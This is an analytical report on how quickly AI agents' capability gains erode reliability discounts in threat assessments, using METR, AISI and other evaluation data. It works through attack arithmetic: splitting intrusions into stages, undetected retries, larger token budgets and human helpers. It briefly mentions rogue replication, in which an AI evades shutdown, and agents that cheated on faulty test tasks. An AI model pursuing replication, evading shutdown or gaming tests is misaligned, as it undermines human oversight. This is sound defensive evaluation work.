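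Robustness is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, so an agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores the same as one that falls from 20% to 18%. Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its results. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, but leaves out safety because an average could hide rare but severe failures.

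An assessor of dangerous capabilities shouldn't rely on the overall score, because outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of it. Another ninth depends on whether the agent takes similar steps each time, and another on whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. These matter to a company that has to audit or budget for an agent, but they rarely decide whether an attack succeeds. However, the Princeton group also reports separate results, which show that outcome consistency remains low and that consistency in general has improved little.

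### Which measure applies to which discount

When an assessor applies a discount because the harmful task is too long for the agent, METR's time horizons are a better guide than consistency scores to how long the discount will last. For example, if the task would take a skilled person eight hours and the agent usually fails at tasks of that length, the discount goes out of date as fast as the horizon grows, even though consistency scores are improving slowly.

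Outcome consistency matters when an agent can sometimes do the task but the attack allows only one attempt. Even then, average consistency over many tasks is a poor guide to how long the discount will last. As agents improve, they begin to succeed every time on some tasks they used to solve only sometimes, and to succeed sometimes on harder tasks they used to fail every time. The average may hardly change, even if the agent can now carry out the particular attack every time. An assessor therefore needs to test each new model with repeated runs on tasks like the attack itself.

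The METR and Princeton findings are largely compatible, though they seem to conflict, because they address different questions. Agents are quickly becoming more likely to succeed at any given task, but they remain inconsistent on tasks at the edge of their ability. For most threats the first finding matters more, because an attacker chooses a particular task and doesn't need the agent to be consistent in general.

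The robustness results apply to the field gap. Most models coped well when tools failed or data arrived in a different layout, and many scored close to the maximum. Assessors therefore have little basis for a discount that assumes ordinary technical faults like these will stop an agent. The exception was reworded instructions, which affected some models much more than others. Rabanser and colleagues did not test agents against adversaries, so their results don't show how well an agent would cope with a defender who changes passwords or cuts off its access.

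Agents' stated confidence has become better calibrated, meaning that it agrees more closely with how often they succeed. But their ability to tell successes from failures has not clearly improved, and on some tests it has worsened. For example, an agent that claims 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not show which attempts failed. When an attack allows retries, this weakness limits an agent that has to judge its own work, but it hardly matters if the target system reveals the result, for instance by letting the agent log in.

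The slow progress may not last. The Princeton group argues that calibration and safety improved because developers worked on them deliberately, and that consistency and the ability to recognise failures are not yet explicit targets. If this is right, consistency could improve quickly once a developer decides to train for it. The evidence is suggestive, because developers may have chosen the easier problems first.

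Reliability standards for legitimate use can also mislead an assessor. The paper cites an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and the Princeton group considers 90% success unacceptable for automated customer service if nobody can predict the failures. A company has to pay for its agent's mistakes, but a criminal who loses little from a failed attempt may accept a success rate far below 90%. An agent that is too unreliable to sell can therefore still be useful for crime.

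### Progress in real work

Agents are improving at real work too, but the field gap does not seem to be narrowing. At OpenAI, agents' estimated success on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On four- to eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Fitting METR's curve to these figures at the midpoints of the two ranges (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives a rough estimate of the 50% horizon: about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, which implies a doubling time of five months. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months, as on METR's tests, it would have grown by a factor of almost 4 in those seven months, instead of 2.6.

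The same fit gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. The agents made their largest relative gains on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve and limited growth in the 80% horizon. In this fit, the reliability gap grew from about 4 to about 8.

These estimates are fragile. A curve with two parameters always fits two points exactly, so the fit can't show whether the curve is right. The 80% horizons are also far below the range of task lengths used to estimate them. Rounding in the published percentages alone means the change could be anything from a slight fall to a little more than a doubling, which is still well short of a fourfold rise.

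*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reaches a similar conclusion from more of OpenAI's data. It estimates that the current 80% horizon at OpenAI is 16 minutes, adjusted upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and errors in the agents' tools. It also finds that this horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's tests would predict, so the gap between performance on tests and in real work is growing.

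These figures could mislead if researchers give agents harder tasks as the agents improve. Success rates would then rise more slowly than ability, even among tasks that take people equally long, because the estimate of human time doesn't capture how vague a request is or how much background knowledge it requires. The field gap may therefore be growing less than the figures suggest, but the figures are not evidence that it is shrinking.

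Evidence from outside the AI companies also shows that a large gap remains. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models that score highest on Epoch's general capability index. A single comparison with a fixed standard can't show a trend, because a model that narrowly misses the standard and one that misses it by a wide margin both count as failing.

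The absolute improvement in OpenAI's data may be the most useful part for a threat assessor. The success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, while the gap between test and field performance probably grew. A discount based on field results can therefore go out of date quickly, even if agents continue to do much better on tests than in practice.

### Limits of the tests

METR has struggled to keep its tests hard enough for the newest agents. Estimating an agent's horizon requires some tasks that it can do and some that it can't, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for its 50% horizon. The top is 13 times the bottom, which is more than a year of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The central estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration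 could have been a statistical artefact.

METR has since added much longer tasks, but long tasks are hard to produce. In March 2026, *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, predicted that METR might be unable to create software tasks long enough to measure agents' horizons through the end of the year. By then, agents had completed some very well-specified projects that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a web browser, although their measured horizons had given little indication that they could.

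The ceiling affects the 80% horizon less. As Marcus observes, a model whose 50% horizon is near the limit of METR's tasks still has plenty of room to improve at 80%. An 80% horizon of four hours falls where METR has more tasks and more recorded human times, so the 80% trend may remain measurable for longer. Errors on the longest tasks still affect it, though, because both horizons come from the same fitted curve.

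Faulty tasks can make an agent's measured horizon too long or too short. In January, METR removed or revised some tasks because agents could easily get a good score without doing the intended work, and others because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was wrong. Counting a run as a success when the agent cheated overstates its horizon, while a failure caused by unclear instructions understates it.

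METR warns that it may measure a model only some time after release, or not at all. The best 80% horizon on its chart may therefore lag behind that of models people already use, and an assessor who waits for the next point will learn of an improvement late.

### Reasons the pace may change

Training budgets could slow the pace. *metr time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons have grown about tenfold a year for recent models, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power. A developer can expand this kind of training much faster than its total budget while that fraction is small, but eventually the two have to grow together. The argument is plausible, but the doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November still implies about tenfold growth a year,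 so the slowdown had not clearly begun.

Using AI in AI research could speed up improvement. METR examined internal data at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's index of test results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it calls this number very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

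*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites another explanation, by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the change. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The acceleration is therefore better evidence of how soon tests will stop supporting a discount than of how fast agents are improving in the field.

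METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, computing power or data. It has little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study. For an assessor, planning with a range of doubling times, perhaps three to six months, is better justified than relying on the latest estimate alone.

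## How many months does a reliability discount buy?

At the pace of improvement reported in November 2026, a fivefold discount lasts a little over eight months and a tenfold discount about a year. Agents' horizons grow exponentially, so even a gap that looks large is only a few doublings.

### The formula

Suppose an agent's 50% horizon on tests is H, and an assessor applies a discount that divides it by k. (This k is the size of the discount, not the number of attempts in pass^k.) The result, H/k, is the agent's usable horizon: the length of task it can complete at the success rate and in the conditions that the attack requires. If the usable horizon doubles every d days, then after t days it is

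(H/k) × 2^(t/d)

The discount runs out when the usable horizon reaches H, the figure the assessor started from. That happens when 2^(t/d) = k, which gives

t = d × log₂ k

The logarithm gives the number of doublings in the discount. An eightfold discount equals three doublings, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so it lasts 330 days at 110 days per doubling. A fivefold discount equals about 2.32 doublings.

A reliability discount delays the date at which an assessor expects agents to manage a harmful task by the same amount, however long the task is. Suppose agents can now complete tasks that take a person H hours, and this length doubles every d days. If an attack would take a person L hours, an assessor who applies no discount expects agents to manage it after d × log₂(L/H) days. An assessor who divides H by k expects it after d × log₂(kL/H) days, which is d × log₂ k days later.

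Part of that time may already have passed, though. If the agent's 50% horizon is twice as long as the attack, one doubling has already happened, so a fivefold discount at 110 days per doubling has 145 days left instead of 255. If the horizon is more than five times as long as the attack, the discount has already run out.

The formula makes three assumptions, each of which can fail. The first is that horizons grow at a steady exponential rate. The second is that the gap stays the same size, so the usable horizon doubles as fast as the horizon on tests. The third is that the time a person needs is a fair measure of how hard the attack is for an agent.

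Ord made an early calculation of this kind in 2025. He took the 50% horizon to be four times the 80% horizon, a gap of two doublings at seven months each. He concluded that in 14 months agents would succeed 80% of the time at tasks they already completed half the time. On METR's curve, the 50% horizon is 4^(1/b) times the 80% horizon, so the gap is always 2/b doublings.

### Durations for typical discounts

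The table applies the formula to four discounts and four doubling times. The durations, in days, are arithmetic and not measurements.

| Discount (k) | Doublings | d = 207 days | d = 131 days | d = 110 days | d = 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 1.26 | 261 | 165 | 139 | 112 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 481 | 304 | 255 | 207 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 688 | 435 | 365 | 296 |
| 69 | 6.11 | 1,264 | 800 | 672 | 544 |

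A discount of 2.4 is roughly the effect of requiring four successes in a row, and 5 is a typical ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. That ratio was about 10 for Claude Opus 4.6. If the hazard rate is constant, the 50% horizon is 69 times the 99% horizon. The doubling time of 207 days is close to the long-run figure of seven months, and 110 days is the 3.6 months reported in November. METR (2026) estimated doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

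The bottom row is the least secure because it rests on assumed values for both the gap and the doubling time at 99% success. An error in the gap alone would have a limited effect on the duration. METR's curve, with a fivefold gap at 80%, implies a 99% gap about three times as large as the constant-hazard figure, but at 110 days per doubling this adds less than six months to a duration of 22 months.

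Ord also estimated how long agents would take to reach higher success rates, assuming a constant hazard and a seven-month doubling time. They would reach a given task length at 80% success about one year after reaching it at 50%, at 90% after about two years, at 99% after about four and at 99.9% after about six, with each further nine of reliability taking two more years. With a doubling time of 110 days, the same calculation gives delays of about 6, 10, 22 and 34 months, and each further nine takes one more year.

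Some attacks require an unbroken run of successes instead of a high average. Zhao's model of repeated runs gives a rough estimate of the delay this adds. In the model, requiring n successes in a row divides the horizon by n raised to a fixed power, which is about 0.62 based on the measured gaps for four successes. If the horizon doubles every 110 days, each doubling of the number of required successes adds about 68 days. Requiring four in a row adds about four and a half months, and requiring sixteen would add about nine. The figure for sixteen depends on the model holding well beyond the runs that researchers used to estimate the power.

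### When both gaps apply

An attack in the real world usually involves both a reliability gap, r, and a field gap, f. If the agent's 50% horizon on tests is H, its 80% horizon on tests is H/r, and its 80% horizon in the field is H/(r × f). The two gaps multiply, so k = r × f. Their durations add, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

t = d × log₂ r + d × log₂ f

If the reliability gap is 5 and the field gap is 3, the total discount is their product, 15. At one doubling every 110 days, the reliability gap accounts for about 8.4 months and the field gap for about 5.7, a total of about 14 months.

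Writing the durations as a sum also shows how much error comes from counting a weakness twice. If an assessor takes OpenAI's 16-minute horizon, which already includes both gaps, and divides it by five for unreliability, the estimated crossing date will be 255 days too late. Mixing units causes an even larger error. If an assessor compares those 16 minutes of experts' time with an attack timed by newcomers, who may need ten times as long, the estimated date could be a year too late.

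*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates a much larger gap, with the *AI 2027* scenario overstating the length of real tasks that agents can do by a factor of more than 100. But it acknowledges that even a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. At 110 days per doubling, the field horizon would catch up in about two years. Today's gap alone therefore can't support the essay's argument that very capable agents are much further away. That argument depends on its evidence that the field horizon is growing slowly.

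### Errors in the gap and in the pace

A discount's duration is proportional to the doubling time but grows only with the logarithm of the discount. If the doubling time falls from 110 days to 55, a fivefold discount lasts 128 days instead of 255. If the doubling time stays at 110 days and the discount doubles from 5 to 10, it lasts 365 days, which is one doubling time longer. To double the duration, an assessor would have to justify squaring the discount, from 5 to 25.

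An assessor with limited research time should therefore usually spend more of it on the pace than on the exact size of the gap. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis he tried. A 10% change amounts to 26 days for a fivefold discount at 110 days per doubling. The choice of period and test set matters far more, since changing the doubling time from 207 days to 89 takes nine months off the same discount.

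ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional. Horizons would then have grown faster than they appear to have, and discounts would last less time than the table shows.

The pace may also change. METR found a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's index of test scores, which an assessor can convert into a doubling time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that about five points on a similar index, run by Epoch AI, correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If a fixed number of points corresponds to a doubling on Anthropic's index too, the acceleration divides the doubling time by 1.9. The long-run doubling time of 207 days would then fall to 109, almost exactly the pace reported in November.

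This agreement is only suggestive, because it compares one company's index with an industry-wide trend. But it is a reason not to divide the recent doubling time of 110 days by 1.9, since that figure probably includes the acceleration already. If a second acceleration of the same size followed, the doubling time would be 58 days and a fivefold discount would last four and a half months.

Gradual changes in the pace of doubling matter most for large discounts. Suppose the next doubling takes 110 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. A fivefold discount then lasts 239 days, compared with 255 at a constant pace, while a 69-fold discount lasts 522 days, compared with 672. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer, the discounts last 272 and 869 days. An assessor can extrapolate two or three doublings with some confidence, but extrapolating six is much riskier.

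### When high reliability improves more slowly

The d in the formula is the doubling time of the horizon at the success rate that the attack requires. Most published doubling times are for 50% success, and using one of those is safe only if the horizon at the stricter success rate grows as fast. In the original METR data, the 50% and 80% horizons grew at about the same rate. Ord gives doubling times of 212 days for the 50% horizon, with a margin of error of about 40 days, and 213 days for the 80% horizon. His proposed explanation is that if an agent's hazard rate halves every seven months, its horizons at every success rate double every seven months.

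If the 80% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon, the discount lasts longer and the gap between the two widens. Suppose the 50% horizon doubles every 110 days and the 80% horizon every 165 days, starting from a fivefold gap. The 80% horizon then takes 383 days to reach the present 50% horizon, compared with 255 days if both doubled every 110 days. By that time the 50% horizon has also grown, and the gap has widened from fivefold to about elevenfold. An assessor who measures the gap again that day will find a larger discount than before, even though agents have just become reliable enough for the attack that the original discount ruled out.

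OpenAI's figures for real research work suggest that how quickly task length doubles depends heavily on the success rate. Its agents reached 35% success on four- to eight-hour tasks in October 2026. They had passed 35% on two- to four-hour tasks in about July, assuming their success on those tasks rose steadily from March to October. At 35% success, then, task length doubled in about three months. The curve fitted to the same data gives a doubling time of five months at 50% success and almost two years at 80%.

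The two-year figure is extrapolated from only two data points, so it is too uncertain to use for planning. The figures for lower success rates depend less on extrapolation, and they matter for attackers who can tolerate failing two times out of three. For these attackers, a discount based on field performance may go out of date as quickly as one based on tests.

### When progress comes in jumps

The best available horizon stays the same until someone releases a better model, then jumps. Suppose that one release every 220 days quadruples the usable horizon, which averages out to a doubling every 110 days. By the formula, a fourfold discount lasts 220 days, but it actually lasts only until the next release, which could be up to 220 days away. A fivefold discount lasts until the release after that, which is 220 to 440 days away, while the formula gives 255. A slightly larger discount can therefore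 last through one more release, which can't be seen from the average pace.

The best 80% horizon jumped this way with Claude Mythos Preview. For an attack requiring a two-hour horizon, an assessor in November 2025 who extrapolated that year's slow pace would have expected agents to reach that horizon in about March 2027. Mythos Preview passed it almost a year before that. Extrapolating the long-run pace of seven months per doubling would have moved the forecast only two or three months earlier.

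Part of that jump may come from METR's curve-fitting or from noise, but noise makes a single release an even worse basis for estimating a doubling time. Averaging the pace over several releases is safer, provided the assessor also asks when the next model is due and whether one release could close the remaining gap.

### A worked example

Suppose that on 1 December 2026 an assessor considers an intrusion that would take 80 hours for a skilled person who is new to the target's network. The attacker needs the agent to succeed 80% of the time against a real target. The best agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours on tests. The assessor uses a doubling time of 110 days, a reliability gap of 5 and a field gap of 3.

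Without a discount, the horizon has to double from 40 hours to 80, so agents reach the threat on 21 March 2027.

With the discount, k is 15 and the usable horizon today is 40/15 hours, or 2 hours 40 minutes. It has to grow thirtyfold, which is about 4.91 doublings (log₂ 30) and takes 540 days, so agents reach the threat on 24 May 2028. The discount accounts for 430 of those days (110 × log₂ 15).

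A single date implies more precision than the inputs allow, so the next table varies them within plausible limits. The doubling time ranges from 90 to 180 days, and the total discount ranges from 8 (a reliability gap of 4 multiplied by a field gap of 2) to 36 (a gap of 6 for each). The starting horizon varies by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is ErnestScribbler's largest systematic error.

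| What changes | Earliest crossing | Latest crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | February 2028 | May 2029 |
| Total discount | February 2028 | October 2028 |
| Starting horizon | January 2028 | October 2028 |
| Doubling time and discount together | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| All three | August 2027 | July 2030 |

The last row assumes the worst error in every input at once, which is unlikely. Errors in the starting horizon may also partly cancel, because the calculation uses only the ratio between the attack's length and the agent's horizon. If both were measured by timing the same kind of people, and all of them were slow, the ratio would still be about right.

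The discount makes the crossing date less certain as well as later. Without it, the range of doubling times puts the crossing between 1 March and 30 May 2027, a spread of three months. With the central discount of 15, the same range gives a spread of about 15 months, because an error in the doubling time accumulates over almost five doublings instead of one.

If the 80% horizon in the field grows more slowly than horizons on tests, the date moves even later. At seven months per doubling, agents reach the threat in October 2029, within the range in the table. At almost two years per doubling, which is a fragile estimate, they would reach it in 2036.

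The assumption that 80 hours fairly measures the threat deserves as much scrutiny as the numbers. A live intrusion has opponents and penalties for mistakes, which METR's tasks mostly lack, so the attack could be harder than its length suggests. An assessor who believes this should use a larger field gap.

The attack may also be easier than its total length suggests. If the 80-hour attack divides into four 20-hour stages, and a person can check the agent's work after each stage and hand it the next, the agent needs only a 20-hour horizon. That requires two fewer doublings and brings the date forward to October 2027. If the attacker can also retry a failed stage without being noticed, 50% success may be enough. The reliability gap then no longer applies, leaving only the field gap of 3, and the usable horizon of 13 hours 20 minutes has to grow by only half. Agents would be capable of the attack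 in early February 2027, more than 15 months before the original estimate, with no change in the agent, the gaps or the pace.

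## Can a discount disappear without a new model?

A discount can disappear without a new model if the test behind it limited the agent's performance. A better scaffold, a larger computing budget, repeated attempts or a human helper can each make an agent more dependable. In published tests, the effect of changing the scaffold or the budget has ranged from nothing to a sevenfold increase in the agent's horizon.

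### Better scaffolds

Some of the largest scaffold effects were measured on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple computer games whose rules and goals the player must work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize got the lower score with its Standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. It got the higher score with features OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and replace older parts of a long record with a summary, a step called compaction.

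Each figure is the best result across several reasoning-effort settings. At the "low" setting the difference was far larger, 17.5% against 98.0%. The better scaffold also cost less, about $19,000 for its best result compared with $26,000.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model than Astra, showed the same effect. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI attributed the model's low scores to the official scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

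These scores measure both whether the agent finishes and how few moves it needs compared with people, so they can't be converted into a reliability gap. But they show that a capable agent can look inept because of how it is tested.

METR found no such effect on software tasks. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% with GPT-5. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50% horizon below one hour with Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes with its own scaffold, although the two sets of tasks weren't identical.

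The most likely explanation is that the Standard scaffold on ARC-AGI-3 removed a memory that OpenAI's models are trained to use, while METR's scaffolds did not impose a similar limit. If so, most of the gain comes from removing an obstacle, and an assessor can look for obstacles by reading failed runs. METR did this and found scoring code that had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks.

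### Larger computing budgets

Assessors usually cap the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) in each attempt, which can hide some of what the model can do. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens in *More compute, more capability*, the best 80% horizon on hacking exercises lengthened from about 2 hours to 14.

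A sevenfold increase is about 2.8 doublings. AISI had estimated that this horizon doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026, so the larger budget had the same effect as about 13 months of progress at that pace. However, the longest exercise in the set is 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. The extra computing is cheap. A run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

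The token budget also affects how fast agents seem to improve, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A discount that appears to last eight months on the smaller budget would last five on the larger one.

AISI also tested agents on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI allowed up to 100 million and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the agents started with access to it, so the result mainly shows how the token budget affects a long operation that nobody interrupts.

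METR's results on software were different again, with larger token budgets adding little. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had 32 million tokens per attempt but improved only modestly beyond 5 million. Quadrupling the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, from 8 million to 32 million tokens, barely changed its time horizon.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five tests with larger budgets than assessors typically use. The table shows the average gain from the increase.

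| Test | Kind of work | Increase in token budget | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in many fields | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | command-line tasks | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
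| HealthBench | medical advice | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are small partly because their usual token budgets are already large. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two tests by about 25%. On HealthBench, even a budget 600 times larger added almost nothing. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and least when feedback is weak.

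Task length probably explains much of METR's result too. AISI finds that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long one. An agent with a horizon under three hours can do few of the tasks that need much more than 5 million tokens. A token budget that was ample for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could therefore be far too small for an agent that can complete a 20-hour task, so an assessor has to look for the plateau again with each new model.

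Some failures would occur no matter how large the token budget was. When McFadyen and colleagues gave the model no feedback on its answers, at least 92% of runs on four of the five tests ended because it kept repeating an answer, and few ended because it ran out of tokens.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

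1 − (1 − p)^n

An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and needs 22 attempts to raise that chance above 90%. If p is zero, the formula gives zero for any n, so retries don't help with a task the agent always fails.

An average success rate of 10% can come from either kind of task, or from a mixture. The table shows three hypothetical agents that all average 10% on a single attempt.

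| Agent | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance on every task | 10% | 41% | 65% | 99% |
| 20% chance on half the tasks, none on the rest | 10% | 34% | 45% | 50% |
| Always solves a tenth of the tasks, never the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Real agents tend to fall between the extremes, as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 84 game-development tasks, giving each model 16 attempts per task. The best model on single attempts, Claude Fable 5, succeeded 51.7% of the time. If it had that chance on every task, it would solve 97% of tasks at least once in five attempts. It actually solved 63.7%, so four retries added 12 percentage points. Six of the tasks were never solved by any model. An assessor who puts an average success rate into the formula will therefore overstate how much retries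 help.

The formula is safer to use when all the attempts are at the same task. In its first round of testing, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. If the true success rate were 30%, five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. But ten attempts are a small sample, compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the chance of at least one success in five attempts could be anywhere from 29% to 99%.

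AISI later received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in six of ten attempts. Chance could explain the difference on this exercise, but the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack that no model had completed before. An assessor who tracks models only by name would miss a change like this.

Retries are useful only if someone or something can recognise a success. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers to the same question. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra answers added 25 percentage points when the models were told whether each one was right, and 9 points when they weren't. Even the 9-point gain overstates the benefit to a user who can't check the answers, because it counts a run as solved if any answer was correct, even though the user wouldn't know which one to use. In a small pilot, though, an AI model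 that chose among the answers recovered much of this lost benefit on some tests.

Splitting a fixed token budget into many attempts doesn't always help. Using ten short runs instead of one long run raised the chance of at least one success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs, because a hard problem can take most of the budget in a single attempt.

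A calculation by METR suggests an upper limit. METR combined the results of whichever agent did best on each task, and this composite had a 50% horizon of about 10 hours, nearly four times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR warns that this figure is biased well upward, because the method selects the luckiest agent after seeing the results.

### Attacks that one failure exposes

Retries help an attacker less if defenders may notice a failure. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and has a probability q of failing in a way that alerts the defenders and ends the attack. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of eventual success is

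p / (p + q)

An agent that succeeds on 10% of attempts is certain to succeed eventually if nobody ever notices a failure. If one attempt in a hundred gives the attacker away, the chance of success is 91%, and if one in ten does, it is 50%. If every failure gives the attacker away, the chance is 10%, the same as for a single attempt. The reliability discount applies in full only in this last case. A defender who gets better at noticing failed attempts can therefore keep a discount valid for longer, even though the agent is no less capable.

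Someone searching a private copy of a program for security flaws can fail almost any number of times, because the program's owner sees none of the attempts. Spending then matters as much as reliability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* points out that the sharp rise in flaws found with Mythos Preview might reflect higher spending, including up to $100 million in usage credits, and that earlier models might have found the same flaws. Mass fraud is similar if one suspicious recipient poses little risk to the criminal.

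An agent that has to stay hidden has much less room for error. METR expects rogue replication to require much more reliability because police and fraud investigators would be looking for the agent. In this threat, an AI system acquires money and computing power and evades attempts to shut it down. Sabotage inside a company that reviews its agents' work also risks detection. Many attacks combine private preparation with a stage that defenders can observe, and an assessor should apply the discount only to the observable stage.

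### A human who handles the failures

A person who takes over when the agent fails can make up for a lot of unreliability, even if the agent itself doesn't improve. Suppose an operation has ten stages and the agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at each, independently of the others. It completes all ten unaided 35% of the time (0.9^10). If a helper can repair one failed stage, the chance of completing the operation rises to 74%, and if the helper can repair two, to 93%.

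A person helping the agent has to notice the failure and know how to fix it. A skilled attacker can often do both, so the agent mostly saves them time and its unreliability offers little reassurance. A novice may get stuck at the same stage as the agent. The same agent can therefore deserve a much larger reliability discount when a novice uses it than when an expert does.

Most of the scaffold tests above leave this route out. METR notes that people usually check in on Claude Code and Codex as they work, whereas its agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, although there was no user. METR's finding that these tools bring no gain therefore applies to unattended agents and is weak evidence about an attacker who supervises one.

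### Models that nobody can withdraw

When a discount no longer holds for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can cap token budgets, refuse more requests, ban accounts or withdraw the model. None of these measures works once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that define it, for anyone to download. People who have copies can keep using them, choose the scaffold and the token budget, and train the model further or remove its refusals.

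*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that if a developer deploys a model widely without thorough elicitation, a technique discovered later may reveal that the safeguards were insufficient. The exposure lasts until the developer responds if the model is hosted, but if its weights are downloadable, it lasts as long as the model is useful to an attacker.

The formula for a discount's duration assumes that better models keep arriving, so it does not apply to published weights. A fixed model improves through separate discoveries, and the gains can run out. On AISI's network attack test, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving well before the token limit. Part of a discount may therefore be permanent, but nobody knows how much at the time of release.

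Developers could leave a margin for improvements discovered later. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) proposed setting this margin by measuring how quickly such improvements accumulate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of only 25% for its description of how it accounts for them.

A margin must also allow for rare successes that the tests missed. An assessor would need about 300 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that an agent's success rate on a dangerous task is below 1%. Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker who could make 300 unnoticed attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Those attempts would cost about $3,000 at AISI's average of $10 a run.

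## How long have past discounts held?

Discounts on AI agents' hacking ability have mostly lasted between two and eight months. Discounts on their ability to do research on their own have lasted longer, though in some cases only because nobody has retested them. METR's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published on 19 November 2025, is the best-documented case because METR stated both its reasons for the discount and the period it covered.

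### METR's six-month projection

METR was concerned with AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and with rogue replication, meaning AI that keeps itself running without people. Either danger could start inside a company before it releases a model, so METR needed an upper bound on what OpenAI might build over the following six months, as well as a measurement of the current model.

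METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. To project it forward, METR used a bootstrap, which draws random samples from the existing results and repeats the calculation on each. Each sample gave a horizon for the model and a growth rate for OpenAI's models over the past few years, and METR extended the horizon at the growth rate from the same sample. It also started the projection 60 days early, in case OpenAI had already had an equally capable model in-house for some time.

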